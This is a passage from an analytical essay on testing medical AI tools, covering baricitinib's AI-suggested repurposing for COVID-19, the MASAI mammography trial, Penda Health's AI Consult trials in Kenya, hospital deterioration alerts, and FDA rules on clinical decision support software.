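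They then asked whether a normal dose of each drug would put enough in the blood to block both targets. Nine of the 16 bound too weakly to AAK1 and its relatives. For three of the others, we can use the published figures to roughly estimate the share of a protein that the drug blocks. This share is *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the peak concentration of free drug in the blood and *K* is the concentration that blocks half of the protein.

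For baricitinib, *C* is 68 nanomolar and *K* for AAK1 is 13 nanomolar. Drugs are usually less potent inside cells than on isolated proteins, and baricitinib is two to five times less potent against its main target. If its potency against AAK1 falls by the same factor, *K* rises to between 26 and 66 nanomolar, and the drug blocks 51% to 72% of the protein.

| Drug | AAK1 blocked | Most strongly affected inflammation protein blocked |
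|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 51–72% | 94–98% |
| Sunitinib | 13–42% | 3% or less |
| Fedratinib | 5–14% | 63–85% |

Sunitinib binds AAK1 slightly more tightly than baricitinib, so a list ranked by binding would have put sunitinib first, even though a safe dose would have done almost nothing against inflammation. Smith and colleagues admit that the method is "not very accurate", because nobody had measured these drugs' effect on AAK1 in cells, but it was accurate enough to reject drugs that failed by a wide margin.

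### The proposal, the laboratory and the first patients

Richardson and colleagues published the proposal in February 2020. *Associations between immune-suppressive and stimulating drugs and novel COVID-19* summarises it as a suggestion that blocking AAK1 might reduce both viral entry and inflammation. A follow-up in April compared the approved drugs again and narrowed them to baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib. The researchers preferred baricitinib partly because patients take it once a day and tolerate it fairly well, according to *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*.

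*Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that Sorrell and colleagues had measured baricitinib's binding to AAK1 in 2016, so the software's new contribution was to connect the drug to COVID-19. Later experiments confirmed the binding and showed that the drug dampens the relevant inflammatory signals in human white blood cells. It also had an antiviral effect in small clumps of human liver cells, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how it would act in a patient's lungs.

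There was also good reason to fear that baricitinib would make the infection worse, because it inhibits JAK1 and JAK2, which pass on the interferon signals that help the body fight viruses. *Insights of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2) pandemic* calls this the biggest concern about the class of drugs. A graph can include both the helpful and the harmful link without showing which matters more in a patient.

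Doctors in Milan gave baricitinib to four patients, and all four recovered. That was weak evidence, because most patients in hospital with COVID-19 recovered anyway. If each patient had a 7.8% risk of death, the rate in the comparison group of a later trial, there was a 72% chance that all four would have survived without the drug.

Larger series soon followed. Smith and colleagues report that baricitinib cut mortality by 95% in Verona, but their summary table lists 25 events in a comparison group of 20 patients, so readers cannot check that figure. Other researchers in Italy and Spain matched treated patients with similar untreated ones. In one comparison, 5 of 37 treated patients died or needed a ventilator, against 13 of 37 untreated, a reduction of 62%. In the other, 9 of 46 treated patients did, against 16 of 46 untreated, a reduction of 44%. But matching can only balance what the hospital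 recorded, and doctors may have withheld an immune-suppressing drug from patients who looked too frail for it.

By the time of the 2021 review *Janus Kinase Inhibitors and Coronavirus Disease (COVID)-19*, there were 11 studies of baricitinib in COVID-19, only one of which was a randomised trial.

### ACTT-2, COV-BARRIER and RECOVERY

That trial was ACTT-2, which the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases ran in eight countries. It began enrolling patients on 8 May 2020, three months after the proposal, and finished by 1 July. Two larger trials followed. Eli Lilly, the drug's manufacturer, paid for COV-BARRIER, and RECOVERY was a British trial that tested many COVID-19 treatments.

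| | ACTT-2 | COV-BARRIER | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 1,033 | 1,525 | 8,156 |
| Comparison | Placebo; everyone also got remdesivir, an antiviral | Placebo; everyone also got usual care | Usual care alone, no placebo |
| Received steroids | 22%, during the trial | 79%, at the start | 95%, at the start |
| Main endpoint | Median time to recovery | Worsening to high-flow oxygen, a ventilator or death | Death within 28 days |
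| Result, with drug and without | 7 days and 8 days | 27.8% and 30.5% | 12% and 14% |
| Ratio for main endpoint (95% confidence interval) | 1.16 (1.01–1.32), above 1 is better | 0.85 (0.67–1.08), below 1 is better | 0.87 (0.77–0.99), below 1 is better |
| Deaths within 28 days | 5.1% and 7.8% | 8.1% and 13.1% | 12% and 14% |
| Ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | 0.65 (0.39–1.09) | 0.57 (0.41–0.78) | 0.87 (0.77–0.99) |

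*Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19*, the report of ACTT-2, shows that adding baricitinib to remdesivir shortened median recovery time by one day. The gain was larger for patients on high-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask, whose median recovery time was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 with placebo. Patients who needed no oxygen did not clearly benefit. The feared harm from weaker immunity did not appear, and new infections were about half as common with baricitinib as with placebo.

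ACTT-2 did not prove that baricitinib reduces deaths, although Smith and colleagues write that it did. The confidence interval runs from a 61% reduction to a 9% increase, and the investigators had not enrolled enough patients to settle the question. The FDA still had good grounds to authorise baricitinib with remdesivir for emergency use, because faster recovery is a benefit in itself. It did so on 19 November 2020, according to *Remdesivir and Its Combination With Repurposed Drugs as COVID-19 Therapeutics*. In mid-2021, *Current Status of Baricitinib as a Repurposed Therapy for COVID-19* still advised against using the drug on its own outside trials.

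COV-BARRIER is harder to interpret because it missed its main endpoint, yet the death rate was more than a third lower with baricitinib. Under the trial's statistical plan, missing the main endpoint meant that the result for deaths could not count as a formal test, so a strict reader would treat it as a strong hint that the drug reduces deaths.

The two results are compatible. Deaths counted as worsening, so about 29% of the patients who worsened on baricitinib died, compared with 43% of those who worsened on placebo. The drug may have done little to prevent patients from getting worse while considerably improving survival among those who did. The investigators also point out that hospitals differ in their choice of oxygen device, whereas death does not depend on local practice.

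RECOVERY's main endpoint was death, and it enrolled more than three times as many patients as the other two trials combined. *Antivirals in COVID-19* describes it as the largest trial of the drug and reports a 13% reduction in deaths. The trial's own report, *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, gives a confidence interval of 1% to 23% for that reduction. Its investigators also combined the result with those of eight earlier trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, and found an overall reduction in deaths of 20% (11% to 28%).

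In May 2022, the FDA fully approved baricitinib for adults in hospital with COVID-19 who need oxygen or a ventilator. *Therapeutic implications of current Janus kinase inhibitors as anti-COVID agents* names ACTT-2 and COV-BARRIER as the trials that supported the approval.

### Why the estimates differ

The results of COV-BARRIER imply that baricitinib saves one life for every 20 patients treated, while those of RECOVERY imply about one in 80. The difference would matter to a hospital deciding how much of the drug to buy.

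Chance explains part of this gap, but probably not all of it. If the true effect had been the same in both trials, a gap this wide would arise only about 2% of the time. Earlier and smaller trials also tend to attract attention when their results are striking. *The Efficacy and Safety of Janus Kinase Inhibitors for Patients With COVID-19* pooled three trials before RECOVERY's results came out and found a 36% reduction in deaths, with an interval of 20% to 49%, entirely above RECOVERY's estimate of 13%.

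Other treatments probably explain some of the rest. Steroids also calm inflammation, so they leave less of it for baricitinib to reduce. In COV-BARRIER, the ratio for death was 0.28 in patients not taking steroids at the start and 0.63 in those taking them, though only 23 patients in the group without steroids died. Nearly everyone in RECOVERY was on steroids, and almost a quarter had also received tocilizumab, another anti-inflammatory drug.

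The trials also enrolled different patients. COV-BARRIER admitted only people with a raised blood marker of inflammation and excluded those already on a ventilator through a breathing tube, while RECOVERY was much less selective. In the pooled analysis of the three earlier trials, the benefit was clearest in patients on ordinary or high-flow oxygen and uncertain in the least and most severely ill.

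Timing and vaccination may also have mattered, since COV-BARRIER finished enrolling in January 2021 and RECOVERY tested baricitinib during the rest of that year. The published averages are not enough to separate these explanations. RECOVERY seems the better guide for doctors now, because its patients received care closer to the current standard.

### Would trials have happened anyway?

Doctors already knew that severe COVID-19 involved an excessive immune response, and they were looking for drugs to calm it. Trials of two other JAK inhibitors, jakotinib and ruxolitinib, were already on the Chinese trial register in early 2020, so researchers could have thought of testing baricitinib without the graph.

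The software may still have saved time. The ACTT-2 investigators cite the AI prediction among their reasons for choosing baricitinib, and picking one JAK inhibitor out of several is useful when trials can test only a few. But if the same trial would otherwise have happened some months later, the software's only contribution was to bring it forward by those months, which could still have saved many lives.

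The antiviral part of the prediction is more doubtful. Most patients in COV-BARRIER had been ill for at least a week, by which time inflammation does much of the damage. Blocking viral entry should help most early on, yet patients who needed no oxygen gained least in ACTT-2. Tocilizumab reduced deaths in RECOVERY by 14%, almost the same as baricitinib, though it blocks only one inflammatory signal and has no known effect on viral entry.

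The ACTT-4 trial compared baricitinib with dexamethasone, a steroid, in patients who all received the antiviral remdesivir. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults* reports that survival without a ventilator did not differ between the groups, although dexamethasone caused more adverse events. In COV-BARRIER, where few patients received remdesivir, baricitinib added to the benefit of steroids. Smith and colleagues speculate that baricitinib's own antiviral effect shows up only when patients receive no other antiviral.

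ACTT-4 tested baricitinib instead of a steroid, and COV-BARRIER tested it mostly on top of one. Both results could occur without an antiviral effect if the two drugs calm inflammation in different ways. A fairer test of the antiviral mechanism would randomise patients to baricitinib or ruxolitinib. Both block JAK1 and JAK2, but by the earlier formula a normal dose of ruxolitinib would block only about 1% of AAK1. If patients did equally well on either drug, the antiviral mechanism would have contributed little.

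A drug can therefore succeed through only part of the mechanism the model predicted. Patients benefit either way, but the difference matters to a company that wants to use the same graph for another virus, because the less obvious half of the predicted mechanism remains unconfirmed in people.

### The drugs nobody remembers

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* presents baricitinib as a case study of what AI can do for drug repurposing. Judging how often such proposals succeed also requires knowing the failures. Smith and colleagues provide the closest thing to a count, and it is discouraging. They mention another team that used a knowledge graph to identify 41 already approved drugs as possible treatments for COVID-19. By July 2021, anti-inflammatory steroids had shown some efficacy and hydroxychloroquine generally had not. As far as Smith and colleagues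 knew, nobody had tested the rest in a randomised trial.

This doesn't give a success or failure rate. Counting the untested drugs as failures would be unfair, but including steroids in a list of 41 drugs is not much of an achievement, because they are an obvious choice for inflammation.

If enough teams publish lists of candidate drugs, at least one is likely to be right by luck. Suppose 50 teams each name ten drugs at random from 2,000, of which three work. There is a 53% chance that at least one team names a working drug, and reviewers would then write about that team and forget the other 49. BenevolentAI did much better than a random draw in one respect, because it narrowed its list to a single drug and published the choice before the trials. But one correct choice is not enough to distinguish a very good method from a mediocre one that got lucky.

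As with cell models, a better test would take lists of drugs that several teams' software had suggested, fixed in advance, and compare them with drugs that specialists had chosen without software. Large trials like RECOVERY, which test several drugs at once, could make this comparison for at least a few candidates.

### When no other treatment is left

Most COVID-19 patients in early 2020 were poor candidates for treatment based on an untested prediction. More than nine in ten of those who received remdesivir without baricitinib in ACTT-2 survived, and there were enough patients for the trial to finish enrolling in eight weeks. Some people died because treatment waited for the trial, but giving every plausible drug to everyone would have made it very hard to find out which ones worked.

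Other patients cannot wait for a randomised trial. In February 2025, researchers led by David Fajgenbaum at the University of Pennsylvania described a man with idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. Existing treatments had failed and he was about to enter hospice care. A machine-learning model had scored about 4,000 existing drugs against the disease and ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, first. He received it and was still in remission almost two years later.

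The case for treating him was strong. He had no other treatment left, so the harm to weigh was mainly adalimumab's side effects. If a recovery is worth 20 times that harm, treatment is justified when the chance of recovery is above about 5%. He also had no time to wait for a trial, and too few people have the disease in this severe form to fill one quickly. Other evidence supported the prediction, as the researchers had found raised activity of TNF, the inflammatory protein that adalimumab blocks, in patients with severe disease.

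Adalimumab weakens the immune system and can cause fatal infections, which might take away the few weeks a dying patient has left. Desperate patients may also agree to almost anything, and a computer's ranking can make a guess seem better supported than it is. Before treatment starts, a specialist who had no part in building the model should confirm that no established option or trial place remains. The drug should have a known dose and known side effects in people, and where possible a laboratory should check that the patient's blood or tissue shows the process the drug is meant to block. The doctor should tell the patient roughly how unlikely success is, and write down in advance what would count as improvement and when to stop.

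His recovery is stronger evidence for adalimumab if such patients rarely recover without it. Suppose the drug was thought to have a 5% chance of working in this disease, and that 60% of patients recover if it works and 10% recover if it doesn't, perhaps because an earlier treatment takes effect late. One recovery then raises the chance that the drug works to 24%. That justifies trying it in the next patient who has run out of options, but not in someone with an effective treatment available.

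Even 24% is too high if doctors report only their successes. If they gave useless drugs to 20 such patients, and each had a 10% chance of recovering anyway, there would be an 88% chance of at least one recovery, and only the recoveries would be reported. Doctors who use a model's suggestion as a last resort should therefore enter the patient in a public register before the first dose, so that deaths are counted too.

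## Trials of AI tools in breast screening, Kenyan primary care and hospital alerts

Unlike the man with Castleman disease, most patients can wait for a trial, but if the tool works, they go without its benefits in the meantime. The strongest case for letting predictions guide care now comes from a few AI tools that investigators have tested on thousands of patients. The results are good for breast screening but less clear for primary care and hospital wards.

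### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Investigators in the MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious findings on the image, according to Lund University.

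The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), is about interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A program can raise the number of cancers found at screening just by picking up harmless ones, so a fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that it finds the dangerous ones. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), epocrates and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* give the main results.

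| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and it showed that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than a margin the investigators had fixed in advance. Despite AusDoc's headline, the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The two rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 19% more. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers outside the luminal A subtype, which tends to grow slowly, and 21% fewer large ones, but these figures come from even fewer cancers.

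Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until the next screening round or never caused any trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers may also be harmless. Following both groups through the next round would help, because the group screened without AI should catch up in the number of cancers found if AI only found them earlier.

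MASAI is also the best evidence so far that AI can improve screening even if radiologists sometimes follow its wrong suggestions, as they did in experiments. Some radiologists in the trial may have looked less carefully at mammograms with low scores. But the AI group missed a smaller share of its cancers than the other group, with no loss of specificity, so any harm from over-reliance was smaller than the benefit. This result applies only to the procedure tested, in which the mammograms most likely to show cancer still had two readers. The suggestion by epocrates that AI-enabled single reading may be an alternative to double reading is therefore too broad.

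### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Primary care covers many more kinds of problem than breast screening does. In Kenya, most primary care patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check its clinicians' decisions. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

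*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The software ran silently, in "shadow mode", for the other half. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that treatment errors still occurred in about 49% of visits, down from about 57%.

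The raters saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two raters judging the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than expected by chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

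When Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment. Those who received drugs that the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate drugs (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

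At first, clinicians mostly did not act on the tool's advice. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, counting the alerts hidden from clinicians in the group without the tool. Penda then coached clinicians, chose colleagues to promote AI Consult, and told each clinician how their record on red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. Before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

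### A randomised trial in the same clinics

Four days after that study ended, a trial with a harder endpoint began in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published its results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

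| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | 39,579 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,347 patients |
| Main endpoint | Errors in the written record | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without |
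| Encouragement to follow alerts | Coaching and comparison with peers | None added |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, in 102 patients compared with 94. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 1,088 patients from the AI group and 401 from the other, while the Pipeline clinic treated 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the unadjusted figures make the tool look worse than it was.

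Both studies used the second version of AI Consult with GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call the earlier tool "almost identical" to the one in the trial. They report that the trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial started in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the report gives the wrong version.

### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies clinicians' records improved but patients' health did not measurably change. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 2,000 records, and those written with AI Consult were better, with 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Korom and colleagues had found no clear difference in how patients felt.

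The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they did not show that the tool has no benefit. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says, more accurately, that the tool did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

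Another difference is that nobody added incentives to follow the alerts during the trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, followed it partly in 57%, and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance.

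Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool before the trial. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult gradually made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared. If the trial recruited mostly the same staff and assigned them to groups again, about half of its comparison group would have already used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Any skills they kept would have reduced the difference between the groups.

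### From accurate alerts to healthier patients

Even a large reduction in errors may have a small effect on outcomes. In an invented example, clinicians see 1,000 patients and make a treatment error in 500 cases. One error in 50 causes the treatment to fail, which makes ten failures. Treatment also fails in ten other patients, which nobody could have prevented, so there are 20 failures without a tool. The table compares this with three ways of using a tool, assuming that the tool does no harm.

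| | Errors flagged | Errors corrected | Errors left | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 0 | 500 | 20 |
| Flags 80% of errors, clinicians correct a fifth of those | 400 | 80 | 420 | 18.4 |
| Flags 96% of errors, clinicians correct a fifth of those | 480 | 96 | 404 | 18.1 |
| Flags 80% of errors, clinicians correct half of those | 400 | 200 | 300 | 16 |

In the second row, the tool detects 80% of errors, clinicians make 16% fewer errors, and treatment failures fall by 8%. A developer could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Making the tool much more accurate prevents only 0.3 more failures, while getting clinicians to correct half of the flagged errors prevents 2.4 more. This suggests that Penda's coaching could matter more than a better model.

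A trial would need about 230,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 18.4, even if each patient were randomised separately. The Kenyan trial had 9,347. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend it after simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Some errors matter even when they don't affect the patient's recovery. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, costs money and encourages resistant bacteria. In the trial, AI Consult did not change how often patients with a fever received antibiotics, but it reduced antibiotic spending by about 15 US cents per patient. The model cost about four cents per patient.

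### Hospital alerts that summon a team

Deaths are common enough among very sick hospital patients to be a practical endpoint. Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, also sells the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score that estimates which inpatients are likely to get worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of what happened when high scores began to trigger automatic calls to a rapid response team, which assesses and treats deteriorating patients at the bedside.

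Across 11 hospital sites, mortality among high-risk admissions fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the teams were called more often. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82. If the alerts caused all of that adjusted difference, they prevented about one death for every 30 high-risk admissions, which would be an unusually large effect for software.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed at the same time. The later patients may have been less sick, or the hospitals may have hired more nurses. The raw odds ratio was 0.76, so adjusting for recorded differences removed about a quarter of the apparent effect. Unrecorded differences could account for more of it.

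Hospitals without the alerts would have been a useful comparison. If mortality in similar hospitals had fallen from 23.1% to 20% over the same period, the alerts could account for only 1.4 of the 4.5 percentage points.

Mortality among high-risk admissions can also fall just because more mild cases are counted as high-risk. Suppose that before the change, 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. Afterwards, nurses measure vital signs more often, and the score picks up 242 milder cases who would have survived anyway. Mortality in the high-risk group falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (231 of 1,242), although no lives have been saved. Counting deaths among all admissions would avoid this problem. Deaths after discharge matter too, because a response team may help a dying patient move to a hospice, and that death would no longer count as a hospital death.

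Even if the alerts did save lives, the study would not show that the machine-learning score was responsible. Alerting the team with a simple rule based on pulse and blood pressure might have worked just as well. This matters mainly to a hospital deciding whether to pay for the model, rather than whether to copy the whole arrangement.

### Testing software as if it were a drug

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London that medicine already has a way to handle treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors often know that a drug helps but not how, and their evidence is an association between taking it and getting better. They can still rely on it because trials have shown that it works for certain patients at certain doses. Machine-learning models are also opaque and depend on associations,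 so London argued that developers should establish their reliability in a similar way, with staged tests that end in trials.

London developed this idea with McCradden, Joshi and others in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023). A drug is useful only with the right dose, schedule and patient, and they call the drug together with these conditions an "intervention ensemble". For an AI tool, the ensemble includes the patients it is for, the threshold for an alert, the limits of safe use, and what staff do with the output. They cite research on Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system that depended heavily on nurses to urge care teams to respond to its warnings.

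Testing then has two main stages. In exploratory studies, researchers vary the conditions to find out where the tool helps and where it does harm. In confirmatory trials, they compare the best version of the whole ensemble with ordinary care. Skipping the second stage is risky. McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that reached clinical trials did no better than standard care. Han and colleagues found a better record, with positive results in 81% of the trials they counted.

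Penda's early work was a good exploratory stage. Its staff found that alerts sent when a patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan. They relaxed the rules on incomplete patient histories, which were setting off too many red alerts, and cut the software's average response time to under three seconds. They also found that coaching made a large difference, but the confirmatory trial left out this added encouragement. On London's view, the two studies tested the same software in different ensembles, so the trial does not settle whether AI Consult with coaching would help patients.

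One objection is that software, unlike a drug, changes too fast for this kind of testing. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and the trial's final results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and version 1.7 to 87.1%. Agweyu and colleagues call their own result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably be better.

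Another objection is that AI tools depend so much on their setting that other hospitals can learn little from one trial. Penda included Kenyan guidelines and the drugs available locally in its instructions to the model, and a clinic in Oslo would have to replace both. A model can also become outdated when a disease changes. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a model that recognises COVID-19 by its symptoms and becomes less accurate as new variants cause different symptoms. They accept that developers cannot exactly copy the procedures used for drugs.

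The objection about settings seems the weaker one. The effects of drugs also depend on the setting, as the different results for baricitinib suggest. London's answer is to test the drug or tool together with the conditions of its use. A hospital considering a trial's results can then check whether its own patients, staff and equipment are similar.

The objection about speed is harder to answer, but it does not justify skipping trials. The amount of new testing could depend on what has changed. If an update only improves the scoring of mammograms, a screening programme can compare the versions on stored images and then run the new one silently. The Norwegian comparison is a good start. But if the programme wants to stop having a radiologist read low-scoring mammograms, it would need a new trial, because a radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so that trial provides little evidence that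 the change is safe.

A new language model is a harder case. Penda designed AI Consult to make it easy to swap models. Penda could use stored records to test whether a new model gives better advice, but not whether clinicians would follow it, and the Kenyan trial suggests that whether they follow it matters a great deal. Penda could give the new model to half its clinicians first and compare how the two groups respond.

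### What waiting costs

One case in the Penda study shows how waiting to use AI tools may harm patients. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician and later died. AI Consult was running in shadow mode, so it logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs without showing them to the clinician. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care.

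An infant in the AI group also died. The software had issued red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The death occurred early in the study, when alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The child might have lived if Penda had spent longer making the software reliable before using it. One death in each group does not show which policy saves more lives, but both early use and delay can harm patients.

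Waiting for MASAI's final result also had drawbacks. More funding could not have shortened the wait much, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Meanwhile, other screening programmes kept assigning two radiologists to every mammogram. In MASAI, AI reduced readings by 44%, saving roughly 47,000 among the 53,000 women in the AI group. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening programmes lack radiologists and that new guidelines recommend screening more age groups. With too few readers, some women may wait longer for their results.

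*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which let the investigators check that the trial was safe before the final result. Screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. This was enough to show that detection had not dropped, and a cautious programme could have begun its own trial at that point.

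Penda now has to decide whether to keep AI Consult, which did not pass its trial. Keeping it seems reasonable. Someone who had no opinion beforehand and accepts the adjusted result would put the chance that the tool reduces treatment failures at roughly 93%. By the rule for using a tool during validation, *q* > *D* / (*D* + *G*), Penda should then keep using it unless the damage it would do if harmful is more than about 13 times the good it would do if helpful. The trial was too small to rule out rare, serious harms, but experts judged that none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events was due to the tool.

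The argument is weaker for clinics elsewhere, because Penda has regular audits, a record system built to work with the tool, and staff who spent months adjusting the alerts. It may also be weaker over a longer period, since 14 days is too short to show whether clinicians lose skills by relying on the tool.

### Randomising the rollout

Health systems usually introduce new software in stages, because trainers can't teach everyone at once. If they choose at random who gets it first, the rollout also serves as an experiment.

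Penda did this by randomising clinicians. Randomising patients would have been impractical, because clinicians would have carried what they learned from AI Consult with one patient over to the next. Each clinician's patients therefore formed a cluster.

The disadvantage of cluster randomisation is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The required number of patients rises by a factor known as the design effect:

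design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who see the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.006. Even with a correlation that small, their 9,347 patients provided only about as much information as 6,200 patients randomised individually.

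Hospitals that all want the tool can use a stepped rollout. They start without it and switch over in a random order until every hospital has it. The 11 sites with the Deterioration Index could have formed three groups:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No alerts | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| Group B | No alerts | No alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
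| Group C | No alerts | No alerts | No alerts | Alerts |

In months 4 to 9, some hospitals have alerts while others do not. If a mild winter lowers mortality everywhere, the analyst can separate that effect from the effect of the alerts by comparing the two sets of hospitals. The last group waits nine months longer than it would if all the hospitals had started together, because the staggered start is needed to test whether the alerts save lives.

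A stepped rollout is harder to analyse than a simple comparison, because more of the data collected with alerts comes from the later months. With only 11 hospitals, one bad outbreak in a single group could distort the result. Every hospital is also scheduled to get the tool eventually, so the hospitals should agree beforehand on which results would stop the next group from switching. Otherwise they could find in month 6 that the alerts do harm and still turn them on for Group B in month 7.

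## Regulation, reporting standards and legal liability

Hospitals that randomise the rollout of an AI tool usually do so by choice. Whether a developer must produce evidence before selling the tool depends largely on whether the law counts it as a medical device. In the United States, the FDA can demand evidence before a company sells a device, but Congress has exempted some clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations). In 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on this exemption and asked for advice on how to regulate generative AI.

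### Four criteria for an exemption

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that software must meet all four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device.

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
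2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives recommendations about it. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, a program that reads mammograms is a device, and so is software that uses sequence data to work out what a gene variant means for a patient. Laboratories already limit the weight they give computer predictions when they interpret variants. A program that uses a patient's records to list suitable cholesterol drugs can qualify for the exemption.

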